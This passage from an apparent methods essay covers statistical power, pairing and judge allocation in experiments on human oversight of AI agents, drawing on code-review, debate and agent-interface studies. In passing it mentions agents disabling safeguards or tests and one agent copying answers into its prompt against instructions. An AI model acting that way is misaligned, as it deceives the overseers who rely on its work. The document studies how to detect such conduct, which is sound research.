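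The four changes that passed the tests are even weaker evidence of how often such changes are mergeable. None of the four was mergeable, and the exact interval extends to 60%. The maintainers in METR's 2026 study would have merged roughly half of such changes, after the adjustment for inconsistency. If half of such changes in the earlier study were mergeable too, all four would be rejected one time in sixteen. The two results are compatible, although the tasks in the earlier study were also much harder. The human versions changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

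### The design effect

These formulas assume independent judgments. In an oversight experiment, each judge usually gives many verdicts, and these are correlated because a careful judge tends to be right more often than a careless one. Verdicts on several episodes of one task, or on several tasks from one codebase, are also correlated.

Suppose that the judgments come in groups of *m*, and that any two judgments in a group have a correlation of ρ (rho). If one judgment has variance σ², the sum of a group's judgments has variance

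mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²,

where the second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs within the group. With independent judgments, the variance would be mσ². Dividing one by the other gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of independent judgments that would give an equally precise average. It equals the actual number of judgments divided by the design effect.

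Suppose that in the 400-hour example five judges work in each condition, each judging 20 episodes, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 100 judgments are equivalent to about 34 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 20 points to 34. If 20 judges handled 5 episodes each, the design effect would be 1.4 and the minimum detectable effect 23 points. For judges who are right 70% of the time on average, a correlation of 0.1 means that their individual accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is plausible for experts who review unfamiliar code.

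Extra episodes cannot fully make up for a shortage of judges. As each judge handles more episodes, the effective sample size approaches the number of judges divided by the correlation ρ. If each condition has its own five judges and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size per condition stays below 50, so the minimum detectable effect cannot fall below 28 points however many hours the team pays for. If the same people judge under both conditions, some of the differences between judges cancel out.

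Grouping can matter a great deal in automated benchmarks too. Miller reports results for DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for correlation within passages. The second figure is 3.05 times the first, so the design effect is 3.05 squared, or about 9.3, and the 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage, allowing for the correlation increased the standard error by just 10%.

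Miller used clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation within groups from the data and need many groups to work well. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly had the right coverage. An experiment with five judges per condition has only five groups in each, so its clustered standard errors are not very reliable.

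### Four maintainers and 296 code changes

METR's 2026 study shows how much the minimum detectable effect depends on what counts as a separate observation. The 24.2-point gap between the automated tests and the maintainers had a standard error of 2.7 points. That gives a minimum detectable effect of about 8 points, so the study was easily large enough to detect the gap.

The standard error comes from resampling individual code changes, and METR notes that it leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. METR divided the agents' merge rates by this baseline, the 68% acceptance rate for human-written changes. The baseline comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% interval is about 13 points either way. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error of the gap to roughly 4.3 points and widens the gap's interval from 19–29 points to 16–33, which is still well above zero.

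Resampling code changes also cannot show how much the result would differ in other projects. The four maintainers came from three projects, and the gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. If we treat these as a random sample from a larger population of projects, the average gap is 28 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 61. The interval is wide because we can't estimate well how much projects vary from only three of them, but it is the relevant interval for anyone applying the result to a new project. The best evidence that the gap exists elsewhere is that all three projects showed it clearly, with standard errors of about 4 to 5 points each.

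The study was too small to compare rates of progress. With a standard error of 5.5, the minimum detectable effect for the difference in trend was about 15 points a year, well above the estimate of 9.6. When METR used only the four models that were state of the art on release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year and its standard error rose to 12.1. In scikit-learn, the difference was in the opposite direction. Having 296 changes doesn't improve precision much here, because the trend depends on how the results compare across just five models.

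METR also converted the results into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when scored by automated tests and about 8 minutes when scored by maintainers. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling time (how long the time horizon takes to double) ran from −158 to 2 months, which METR calls "so wide that it is hard to take seriously".

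The interval for the doubling time is wide partly because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, so METR had to extrapolate beyond the data. Another reason is probably that the data barely rule out zero growth. According to the maintainers, the five models had time horizons of 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes. Doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a rate close to zero would make it extremely long.

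### Debate experiments

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person who knows less than they do decides which is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this mostly with human debaters. Judges answered questions about short stories they could not read, while the debaters had the full text and could quote from it. The comparison was consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

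The standard error of this 10-point difference is about 5.3 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 15 points. If the true difference was 10 points, a study of this size had a slightly less than even chance of detecting it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the observations were not fully independent. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, and the judges varied in skill, with the two most accurate making no mistakes in 36 debates. At about 13 judgments per person, a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same person would give a design effect of 1.6 and raise the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.11. This adjustment is too pessimistic to the extent that the same people judged both debates and consultancies, and Michael and colleagues ran additional checks with partial controls. Still, the result is more suggestive evidence for debate than firm proof.

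Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater or consultant. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. But the confidence interval for debate's advantage runs from about −15 to 10 percentage points, which includes a benefit as large as the one they found with human debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 human judgments. Participants recruited online chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the main result, which comes from 92 of the 507 participants, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for testing several hypotheses). Nineteen of the 92 switched from the wrong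 statement to the right one, and four switched the other way.

Because each person served as their own comparison, this test could detect a smaller change than a test between two groups of about 90 people. The comparison between the debate and consultancy groups was less precise. After consultancy, 48.8% of 80 participants were right, 9 points fewer than after debate, but the interval for debate's advantage runs from about −6 to 24 points. The consultancy group had also started 10 points higher, so comparing how much each group improved is fairer. On that measure, debate did better by 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests. Debate was probably more helpful than consultancy, but its advantage could be small.

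In a third experiment, 89 participants read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was within 1 point of that of the 92 participants who answered the debated question, and Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. However, the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, so the result is weak evidence that debate helps equally on both. Debate could have helped 13 points more on the debated question, which would be most of the 16-point gain.

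Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 200 participants to detect a "medium" interaction between the type of experiment and participants' prior beliefs, and they recruited well over twice that number. But enough participants for one comparison doesn't guarantee enough power for the others. The minimum detectable difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was about 21 points. Although each debate took only minutes to read and the participants were not experts, the groups were about the same size as those in the 400-hour example.

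### Why significant results from small studies are often too large

In the 400-hour example, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a difference must be at least 12 points to be significant. If the assistant's true benefit is 10 points, a study that measures it exactly will get a non-significant result, and only studies that overestimate it can reach significance.

The table below shows what would happen if researchers repeated the study many times, with 100 episodes per condition and unaided judges who are right 70% of the time.

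| True improvement | Power | Average size of a significant result | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 15 points | 19% |
| 5 points | 12% | 15 points | 2% |
| 10 points | 38% | 16 points | under 0.1% |
| 16 points | 80% | 18 points | under 0.1% |
| 20 points | 95% | 21 points | under 0.1% |

The exaggeration is slight when power is high, but when power is low, significant results average about 15 points whether the true improvement is 2, 5 or 10 points. A reader who sees only that the assistant "significantly improved accuracy by 15 points" can therefore infer very little about the size of the benefit. If the true improvement is 2 points, nearly one in five significant results would wrongly indicate that the assistant makes judges worse.

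The same reasoning applies to published studies. Michael and colleagues found a 10-point difference with a standard error of 5.3 points, so a much smaller difference would not have been significant. If the true advantage of debate in their setting was 5 points, any significant result in its favour would have been at least double that.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives, but it makes the exaggeration of effect sizes worse, because results have to be even larger to count as significant. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with 92 participants, only a gain of roughly 14 points or more would have passed the corrected threshold. The 16-point gain they observed is therefore quite likely an overestimate, even though the counts of 19 and 4 make it hard to believe that debate had no effect.

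The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. If researchers reported every estimate regardless of its p-value, the estimates would be too high about as often as too low. A second study helps because its estimate isn't selected for significance, as long as the team publishes it whatever it finds.

### What small studies are useful for

Small studies are nearly worthless for testing a small improvement, because they have low power and exaggerate the effects they find. A team that expects its assistant to add 5 points would spend all 400 hours on a study with a 12% chance of a significant result, and that result would probably be about three times too large. The team would do better to find a larger budget or a more efficient design.

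But some effects are large. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the chat assistant raised participants' accuracy by 18 points on one set of questions and 28 points on the other. A study with 50 episodes per condition has 80% power to detect a 28-point improvement.

A few episodes can also rule out a method that fails badly. Suppose judges with an AI assistant review ten episodes in which the agent disabled a safeguard, and accept eight of them. The exact interval for their false positive rate runs from 44% to 97%. That estimate is very imprecise, but a review process that misses even 44% of such episodes is too unreliable to use. Catching all ten would be much less informative, because the true false positive rate could still be as high as 31%.

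Teams can also combine small studies. Four studies the size of the 400-hour example, each testing the same assistant on similar tasks, would together have 400 episodes per condition and a minimum detectable effect of about 10 points. This only works if the teams publish their data whether or not their own results were significant.

A small study also provides estimates for planning a larger one, such as the judging time, the unaided accuracy and the correlation between verdicts from the same judge. Some of these estimates will be rough. With five judges, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of accuracy between judges runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, assuming that their accuracies are normally distributed. A cautious team would plan for a design effect well above the one it estimated.

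METR's two studies of code changes illustrate this progression. The 2025 study was too small to measure the gap between automated tests and human review, but its reviewers repeatedly found the same faults, including missing tests and poor documentation. For the 2026 study, METR had maintainers review the code instead of its own staff and increased the number of tasks from 18 to 95. It also added the human baseline, which reduced the estimated gap from 35 points to 24.

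## Comparing oversight conditions on the same episodes

So far, each condition in the 400-hour example has had its own 100 episodes. If the assisted judges happened to get easier episodes, the assistant would look better than it is. In a paired design, judges assess the same episodes under both conditions, so neither condition can get easier ones. Pairing also halves the number of episodes needed for a given number of judgments.

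Comparing oversight conditions on the same episode requires a recording, because an agent given the same task twice will take different steps and make different mistakes. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested a tool that turns an agent's finished run into an editable diagram. The researchers chose one run for each of five tasks and showed the same runs to participants with and without the diagram. All five runs contained errors, so the study could not show how the diagram affects reviews of error-free runs.

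### Why pairing makes a study more precise

Score each verdict 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For each episode, let *a* be the score of the assisted verdict and *u* the score of the unaided one. The average of *a* − *u* over *n* episodes is the difference in accuracy, and its variance is

[Var(a) + Var(u) − 2Cov(a, u)] / n.

In an unpaired design, *a* and *u* come from different episodes, so the covariance is zero. In a paired design it is usually positive. Judges can easily reject an export that crashes when opened, with or without help, and they can easily miss one disabled test either way. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is *r*, the variance becomes

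2σ²(1 − r) / n.

Suppose that judges in the 400-hour example assess the same 100 episodes once in each condition, which still makes 200 judgments. With a correlation of 0.5, the minimum detectable effect falls from 20 points to 14, and the chance of detecting a true improvement from 70% to 80% rises from a little under 40% to roughly 60%. With a correlation of 0.3, the minimum detectable effect falls to 17 points and the chance of detecting the same improvement rises to roughly 50%.

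The team also needs 100 fewer episodes, which cuts the cost from $92,000 to $67,000 at the prices assumed earlier ($50 for each run and $200 for each reference verdict). The benefit is larger if the 400 hours must also cover reference verdicts that take 8 hours each. Under that constraint, the unpaired study had 20 episodes per condition and could detect only a 44-point difference. A paired study can judge each of 33 episodes under both conditions, and can detect a difference of 24 points if the correlation is 0.5, or 29 points if it is 0.3.

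Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two AI models on the same test. Applied to episodes and judges, it is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

- δ is the minimum detectable effect.
- z_α/2 and z_β are 1.96 and 0.84, as in the previous section, so the first bracket squared is about 7.84.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of judgments per episode in conditions A and B.
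- σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much verdicts on a single episode vary from one judgment to the next, averaged over episodes.
- ω² measures how much the benefit of one condition over the other varies between episodes. If x_A and x_B are the shares of all possible judges who would be right about an episode in each condition, ω² is Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B).

With one judgment per condition, the second bracket is the variance of *a* − *u*. For accuracies near 50% and a correlation of 0.5, it equals 0.25. Detecting a 10-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 episodes, or 784 hours of judging. This is about half of what the unpaired design needs. The formula assumes that episodes are independent, so it underestimates the number needed if many of them come from the same codebase.

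### McNemar's test for yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose that the 100 paired episodes give these results:

| | Assisted verdict right | Assisted verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided verdict right** | 65 | 5 |
| **Unaided verdict wrong** | 15 | 15 |

The unaided judges assess 70 episodes correctly and the assisted judges 80, the same totals that gave an interval of −2 to 22 points in the unpaired study. Both verdicts are right or both are wrong in 80 of the episodes, so the difference comes entirely from the other 20, where the assisted judges are right in 15 and the unaided judges in 5.

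McNemar's test uses only those 20 episodes. If the assistant made no difference, each would be equally likely to favour either condition, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.04. The 95% interval for the improvement now runs from about 1 to 19 points.

The power of this test is harder to plan because researchers can't choose how many verdicts will differ. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) worked out the requirements for matched pairs of requests in *Qistas*, a protocol for checking whether language models treat social groups in Iraq alike. In their test of refusals, a pair is informative only if the model answers one request and refuses the other. They had planned 30 pairs. If 30% of those are informative, there are only 9, and the test has 80% power only if about 91% of them go in the same direction. They increased the number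 to 50 pairs, which gives 15 informative pairs at the same rate and lowers the required share to 84%. With 25 informative pairs, the required share is 77%. If 25 of 100 episodes in an oversight experiment had differing verdicts, that share would mean a difference of 13 or 14 percentage points between the conditions, which matches the formula above.

The test is weaker when a team looks at only one kind of error. If half of the 100 episodes are bad and the verdicts with and without the assistant differ on a fifth of those, only ten episodes help show whether the assistant reduces false positives. The verdict with the assistant would have to be the correct one in about nine of those ten for the study to have adequate power.

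The same reasoning can reduce the number of reference verdicts a team needs. If both judges accept a code change, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference in their accuracy on that episode is zero whatever the reference verdict would be. The team can therefore collect the judgments first and get reference verdicts only where the judges disagreed. If a reference verdict takes 8 hours and the judges disagree on a fifth of the episodes, the average time per episode falls from 12 hours to 5.6, and 400 hours cover 71 episodes instead of 33. However, the team would then know only which condition is more accurate, and both groups might be approving the same bad changes. To estimate either group's accuracy, the team also needs reference verdicts for a random sample of the episodes on which the judges agreed.

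### Judges remember what they have seen

The simplest way to pair is to have the same person judge each episode twice, once with the assistant and once without, but the first judgment would affect the second. An engineer who found with the assistant's help that the access test was disabled will remember it when reviewing the same change alone. Statisticians call this effect of one condition on later results carry-over.

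Half of the judges could start with the assistant and half without it. This counterbalancing cancels effects that depend only on order, such as fatigue, because they affect both conditions equally, but it does not cancel the effect of memory. Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time alone and 80% with assistance. Those who start alone score 70% and then 80%. Those who start with assistance remember what the assistant showed them and score 80% both times. The unaided average is then 75%, so the measured improvement is 5 points instead of 10.

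A waiting period might help judges forget. Drug trials use such a gap, called a washout, to let the drug leave the body, and radiology studies use a similar gap between readings. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) points out that a washout often isn't feasible for software engineers, because they would have to unlearn a technique or tool. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) used a 30-minute break between conditions, but noted that researchers usually don't know beforehand how long the break must be. Two hours spent on one code change probably leave a more lasting memory than a noisy room does. A gap of several weeks would lengthen the study, and some judges might drop out.

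Another approach is for the judge to give a verdict unassisted, then read the assistant's analysis and revise the verdict if needed. If the first verdict takes two hours and the revision adds only half an hour, 400 hours cover 160 episodes. If judges change 10% of their verdicts, the minimum detectable effect is about 7 percentage points. But this design tests the assistant as a second opinion on work the judge has already studied. It doesn't measure how much time the assistant would have saved, and any improvement might come partly from the extra half hour.

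Judges may also be reluctant to revise a verdict they have just given. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, saw an AI system's assessment and could then change their ratings. They revised 17% of their ratings after seeing correct AI output and 21% after seeing output with planted errors. They often noticed the planted errors without changing their ratings, so a team that recorded only revisions would miss much of how the experts responded to the AI output.

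The most practical solution for long episodes is to have one judge assess each episode alone and another assess it with the assistant, so neither has seen it before. Each judge works in both conditions, but on different episodes. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe this counterbalanced design in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. It can't separate the effect of the condition from a particular judge's skill with a particular episode. If the assisted judge knows the billing software well, for example, the assistant will seem more helpful than it was. Random assignment makes such an advantage equally likely in either condition, but these differences in skill still add noise.

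### Assigning four judges to eight episodes

In the table below, U means the judge works unaided and A means the judge has the assistant. Everyone judges episodes 1 to 4 in the first half of the study and episodes 5 to 8 in the second.

| | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Ep. 6 | Ep. 7 | Ep. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | U | U | – | – | – | A | – | A |
| **Judge 2** | – | – | U | U | A | – | A | – |
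| **Judge 3** | – | A | – | A | – | – | U | U |
| **Judge 4** | A | – | A | – | U | U | – | – |

Each episode gets one verdict in each condition, and no judge sees an episode twice. Each judge gives two verdicts in each condition, so a generally strict or careless judge affects both conditions equally. Both verdicts on an episode come from the same half of the study, so practice and fatigue affect them equally. Twelve copies of this pattern, with new episodes each time, would use 384 of the 400 hours.

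The table is based on a Latin square, a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and each column. The rows are two groups of judges (1 and 2, 3 and 4), the columns are two batches of episodes, and the groups swap conditions between batches. If judges 1 and 2 happened to know the codebases in the second batch, their advantage would look like a benefit of assistance, so the team should assign judges and episodes at random.

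This design prevents judges from remembering an episode, but they can still learn habits. Judges 3 and 4 may learn from the assistant to look for disabled tests and keep doing so when they work alone. If they retain half of a 10-point benefit, the measured improvement will be 10 points in the first half of the study and 5 in the second, for an average of 7.5. Researchers should therefore report the two halves separately. The first half avoids this problem, but it has only half the data and compares different people.

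In software engineering, researchers often ignore these effects. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 experiments in which participants worked under more than one condition. All came from publications that cited guidelines for analysing such designs, but only about 3% of the experiments included carry-over in their statistical models. The guidelines recommend a mixed model that has separate terms for condition, period, order of conditions and carry-over, and allows for differences between participants. METR checked for order effects across the waves of its maintainers' reviews.

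Testing for carry-over first is of limited help. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) describes an older procedure that uses the second period's data only if a test finds no carry-over. That test compares people who had the conditions in different orders, so differences between people make it imprecise. With four judges, it would miss all but very large carry-over effects.

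A team could avoid carry-over between conditions by giving each condition its own judges and having them all assess the same episodes, but this can greatly reduce precision. The previous section considered five judges per condition with 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts by the same judge. With separate episodes, the minimum detectable effect was 34 points. If the conditions share episodes and verdicts on the same episode have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 31, because the differences between the two groups of judges remain. If all ten judges instead work in both conditions, each judging ten episodes alone and ten others with the assistant, it falls to about 13. That figure assumes that all judges benefit equally from the assistant, so the real minimum would be somewhat higher. Unless using the assistant is likely to change how judges work without it, having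 the same judges in both conditions is worth the risk of carry-over.

### Two recent studies of agent oversight

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) used this kind of counterbalancing to test *AgentGUI*, a new interface for following AI agents. They recorded four runs of 19 to 40 minutes. In two, an agent trained an image classifier, and in the other two it improved a prompt for medical questions. Eight participants each read one run of each kind, one in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard. Half the participants started with AgentGUI, and each run had two readers in AgentGUI and two in the dashboard.

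Participants answered 93% of questions about the runs correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, down from 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). Zhao and colleagues calculated each person's difference between the two interfaces and applied a sign-flip test. If the interfaces were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. With eight participants, there are 256 possible combinations of signs. For accuracy, 8 of these gave an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 8/256 = 0.031.

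If the eight differences were roughly normally distributed, this p-value would correspond to an interval of about 2 to 24 points for the gain in accuracy. They may not have been, because one participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. The other seven averaged about 84%, so the typical gain was probably less than 13 points. The test also accounts only for variation between participants, so it can't show whether the result would hold for runs other than these four. Judd and colleagues warn that ignoring variation in the material people judge can produce far too many false positives.

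Participants answered questions about what the agent had done, how long steps took and which files it had written, and they were told where to look. In one of the prompt-writing runs, the agent had copied answers into its prompt against instructions. A participant could answer many questions about that run correctly without deciding whether the work was acceptable. The study is therefore good evidence that AgentGUI helps people find information faster, but only indirect evidence about oversight.

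Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants for verdicts, using an interface called Magentic-UI for the standard display. All twelve participants judged the same eight answers, and the researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks were paired with each one. They report the gain in accuracy, from 72.9% to 77.1%, as a standardised effect of 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. In percentage points, the interval is roughly −12 to 22.

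This interval is almost the same as the one for 96 independent verdicts, −13 to 21, so having each person use both interfaces gained little precision here. This is probably because each person gave only four verdicts per interface. At 75% accuracy, chance alone would make scores based on four verdicts vary between people with a standard deviation of about 22 points, roughly what the reported effect size implies. Comparing each person's scores on the two interfaces removes lasting differences in skill, but not this chance variation. More verdicts per person would have reduced it, but the sessions already lasted an hour.

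An earlier study in the same paper shows why the balancing was worthwhile anyway. Twelve participants tried three ways of summarising the agent's work, but each summary came with its own three tasks. Participants correctly rejected 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each percentage is based on only two wrong answers, which differed between summaries, so the 26-point gap could be due to the list having easier tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who note that this study was not balanced by task, built their new interface mainly around the list. In the balanced comparison, the new interface improved overall accuracy by 4 points.

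### When pairing gains little

A correlation of 0.5 between two people's verdicts on the same episode is probably optimistic. If the chance of a correct verdict is spread evenly across episodes from 0% to 100%, and assistance doesn't change which episodes are hard, the correlation is only 0.33, because most of the variation comes from different judges reaching different verdicts on the same episode. If the chance is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, which may be more realistic for experts, the correlation is 0.11, and pairing 100 episodes reduces the minimum detectable effect only from 17 points to 16. A correlation of 0.5 would require many episodes that nearly everybody gets right or nearly everybody gets wrong.

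Data on AI models suggest a similar range. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on the same 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.57 to 1.28 percentage points, which implies a correlation of about 0.34. Adding 50% more questions would have reduced it by the same amount. Even so, 5 of the 15 comparisons between models were significant both with and without pairing.

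His first attempt at a mixed model lost even this gain, and the standard error went back to 1.57 points, because the model had a term for the subject of each question but none for the question itself. The equivalent mistake in an oversight experiment would be to include a term for the codebase but not for the episode.

Pairing can even reduce precision if the correlation is negative. This could happen if the assistant helps people find problems they usually miss but leads them to dismiss ones they would have found alone. Overall accuracy might then stay the same even though verdicts differ on a large share of episodes. Researchers should then check which episodes people judged correctly only with the assistant and which only without it, since an assistant that makes people miss obvious problems could be dangerous even if it helps them find subtle ones.

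When reference verdicts take a long time to produce, pairing is worthwhile even with a weak correlation. If each verdict takes 8 hours and the 400 hours have to cover them, a paired study with a correlation of 0.1 can detect a difference of 33 points, compared with 44 points for a study that uses separate episodes. Most of that improvement comes from using each reference verdict twice.

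## More episodes or more judges per episode

In the paired version of the 400-hour example, each of 100 episodes gets one verdict with the assistant and one without. The team could instead use its 200 judgments on 50 episodes, with two verdicts per condition on each, and learn more about each episode but see half as many. The better choice depends on where the variation in verdicts comes from and how much a new episode costs.

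### Variation between episodes and between judges

Miller's formula for paired designs separates two kinds of variation. The between-episode variance, ω², arises because the assistant helps more on some episodes than on others. The within-episode variance, σ², arises because judges disagree about the same episode in the same condition.

Suppose that each of *n* episodes gets *K* verdicts per condition, all from different judges, and that σ² is the same in both conditions. The variance of the measured difference in accuracy is then

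(ω² + 2σ²/K) / n.

Judging each episode more often shrinks only the second term, while adding episodes shrinks both. With unlimited judges, the team would know exactly how much the assistant helps on these *n* episodes but would still be uncertain about all others.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, σ² is half the share of episodes on which two judges in the same condition disagree. If a share *x* of judges would be right about an episode, the variance of their verdicts is *x*(1 − *x*), and two of them disagree with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, so σ² would be about 0.145 if none of them had declared ties. A team can estimate σ² only if at least some episodes get a second verdict in the same condition. With one verdict per condition, it can't tell whether two verdicts differ because of the assistant or because of the judges.

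Assume that two judges disagree on 20% of episodes, so σ² is 0.10, and that ω² is 0.05, which means that the benefit has a standard deviation of about 22 points between episodes. With 100 episodes and one verdict per condition, the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √((0.05 + 0.20)/100) = 14 points.

With 50 episodes and two verdicts per condition, it is

2.8 × √((0.05 + 0.10)/50) = 15 points.

More episodes are slightly better here. If new episodes cost nothing, one verdict per condition is always at least as good as several, however much judges disagree, because for a fixed number of judgments the variance is proportional to Kω² + 2σ², which never decreases as *K* increases.

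In an example from Miller, two AI models answer the same 198 questions, and the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one answer per question. Collecting ten answers per question reduces it to 7.5 points, which is worthwhile when an extra answer costs a few cents. Asking ten times as many questions once each would reduce it to 4.2 points with the same number of answers.

People who design medical exams also have to choose between more cases and more examiners per case. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2024 analysis of a specialist exam in Australia and New Zealand, analyzed 1,184 scores that examiners gave trainees on clinical cases. Differences between cases, including how well a case suited a particular trainee, accounted for 63.4% of the variance, while differences in examiners' strictness accounted for only 3.5%. Each trainee was examined on two cases,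 with two examiners per case. The reliability of the result was 0.42, where 1 would mean that scores reflected only the trainee's ability. The published variance components imply that four cases with one examiner each would raise the reliability to about 0.57 without more examiner time.

### The best number of judges when episodes cost something

In practice, a new episode needs an agent run and a reference verdict. Write *c*ₑ for this cost per episode and *c*ⱼ for the cost of one judgment. With two conditions, *n* episodes cost n(*c*ₑ + 2K*c*ⱼ), so a fixed budget buys fewer episodes as *K* rises. The variance that a given budget can achieve is proportional to

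(ω² + 2σ²/K)(*c*ₑ + 2K*c*ⱼ).

If we multiply this out, two of the four terms depend on *K*. One is 2Kω²*c*ⱼ, which grows with *K*, and the other is 2σ²*c*ₑ/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for *K* gives

K = √((*c*ₑ/*c*ⱼ) × (σ²/ω²)).

The formula gives more judges per episode when episodes are expensive relative to judgments, or when disagreement between judges is large relative to the variation in benefit between episodes. A result below 1 is rounded up to one judge per condition.

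Suppose the 400 hours must also cover reference verdicts, which take 4 hours each. With 2 hours per judgment and the same variances as before, the best number of judges per condition is √(2 × 2) = 2. The table shows the minimum detectable effect for different choices.

| Verdicts per condition | No cost per episode | 4-hour reference verdict | 8-hour reference verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points | 20 points | 24 points |
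| 2 | 15 points | 19 points | 22 points |
| 3 | 17 points | 19 points | 21 points |
| 4 | 18 points | 20 points | 22 points |

With 4-hour reference verdicts, the best and worst choices differ by only about one point. A team therefore doesn't need precise estimates of the two variances, which would take many hours to get. Judging just 20 episodes twice in each condition would use 160 of the 400 hours. The choice matters more with 8-hour reference verdicts, but even then most of the gain comes from adding a second judge.

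The assumed variances may understate how much judges disagree. If each episode's share of correct verdicts is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, σ² is about 0.17, and two judges disagree on a third of episodes. With an ω² of 0.04 and 4-hour reference verdicts, the best number of judges rises to three per condition, which lowers the minimum detectable effect from 24 points with a single judge to 22.

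The formula also works with money. At the prices assumed earlier, an episode costs $250 (a $50 run and a $200 reference verdict) and a judgment costs $200. The best number of judges per condition is then 1.6, and two judges give the same precision as one for about 3% less. If each run cost $400, as a 12-hour PaperBench attempt does, two judges would be 16% cheaper than one.

### Why studies of human ratings seem to disagree

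Researchers who evaluate AI models with human raters have studied the same trade-off, and their recommendations appear to conflict.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend a single rating per item. They had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators for every document. They used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and checked how often a repeated study agreed with the original. Two studies agreed if every significant difference between translation systems in one went in the same direction in the other. Studies that rated *n* documents once each were consistently more likely to agree with their repeats than studies that rated *n*/2 documents twice each.

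Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used seven datasets in which people had rated short texts, for instance on how toxic or offensive a comment was. No dataset had enough ratings to test every design, so they fitted statistical distributions to the data and simulated the rest. They also simulated two AI models, one with the same distribution of answers as the human raters and one with a slightly distorted distribution, and tested which designs could detect that the second was worse. On some measures, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item worked better than spreading the same total number of ratings over more items.

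Much of the conflict comes from the measure. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score. In an average, a harsh rating of one document and a lenient rating of another partly cancel out, so the ranking doesn't require knowing the exact quality of either document. The translators' data show this. Two translators agreed only weakly on the ranking of systems on a single document, with a correlation of 0.40 for English to German and 0.29 for English to Chinese. The correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.85 when they ranked the systems over all the documents they had both rated.

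Among other measures, Homan and colleagues used mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average answer on an item and the average human rating of it. Noise doesn't cancel out in an absolute distance. Suppose that ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1 point, and compare a perfect model with one that is off by half a point. With one human rating and one model answer per item, the perfect model has an average measured error of 1.13 points and the worse model 1.20, a gap of only 0.07. With 100 of each, the gap is 0.39. More ratings per item therefore widen the measured gap between the models as well as reducing the noise around it. When Homan and colleagues instead counted how often each model came closer to the human average, adding items worked better than adding ratings per item. They explain that small changes in a score rarely change which model is closer on an item.

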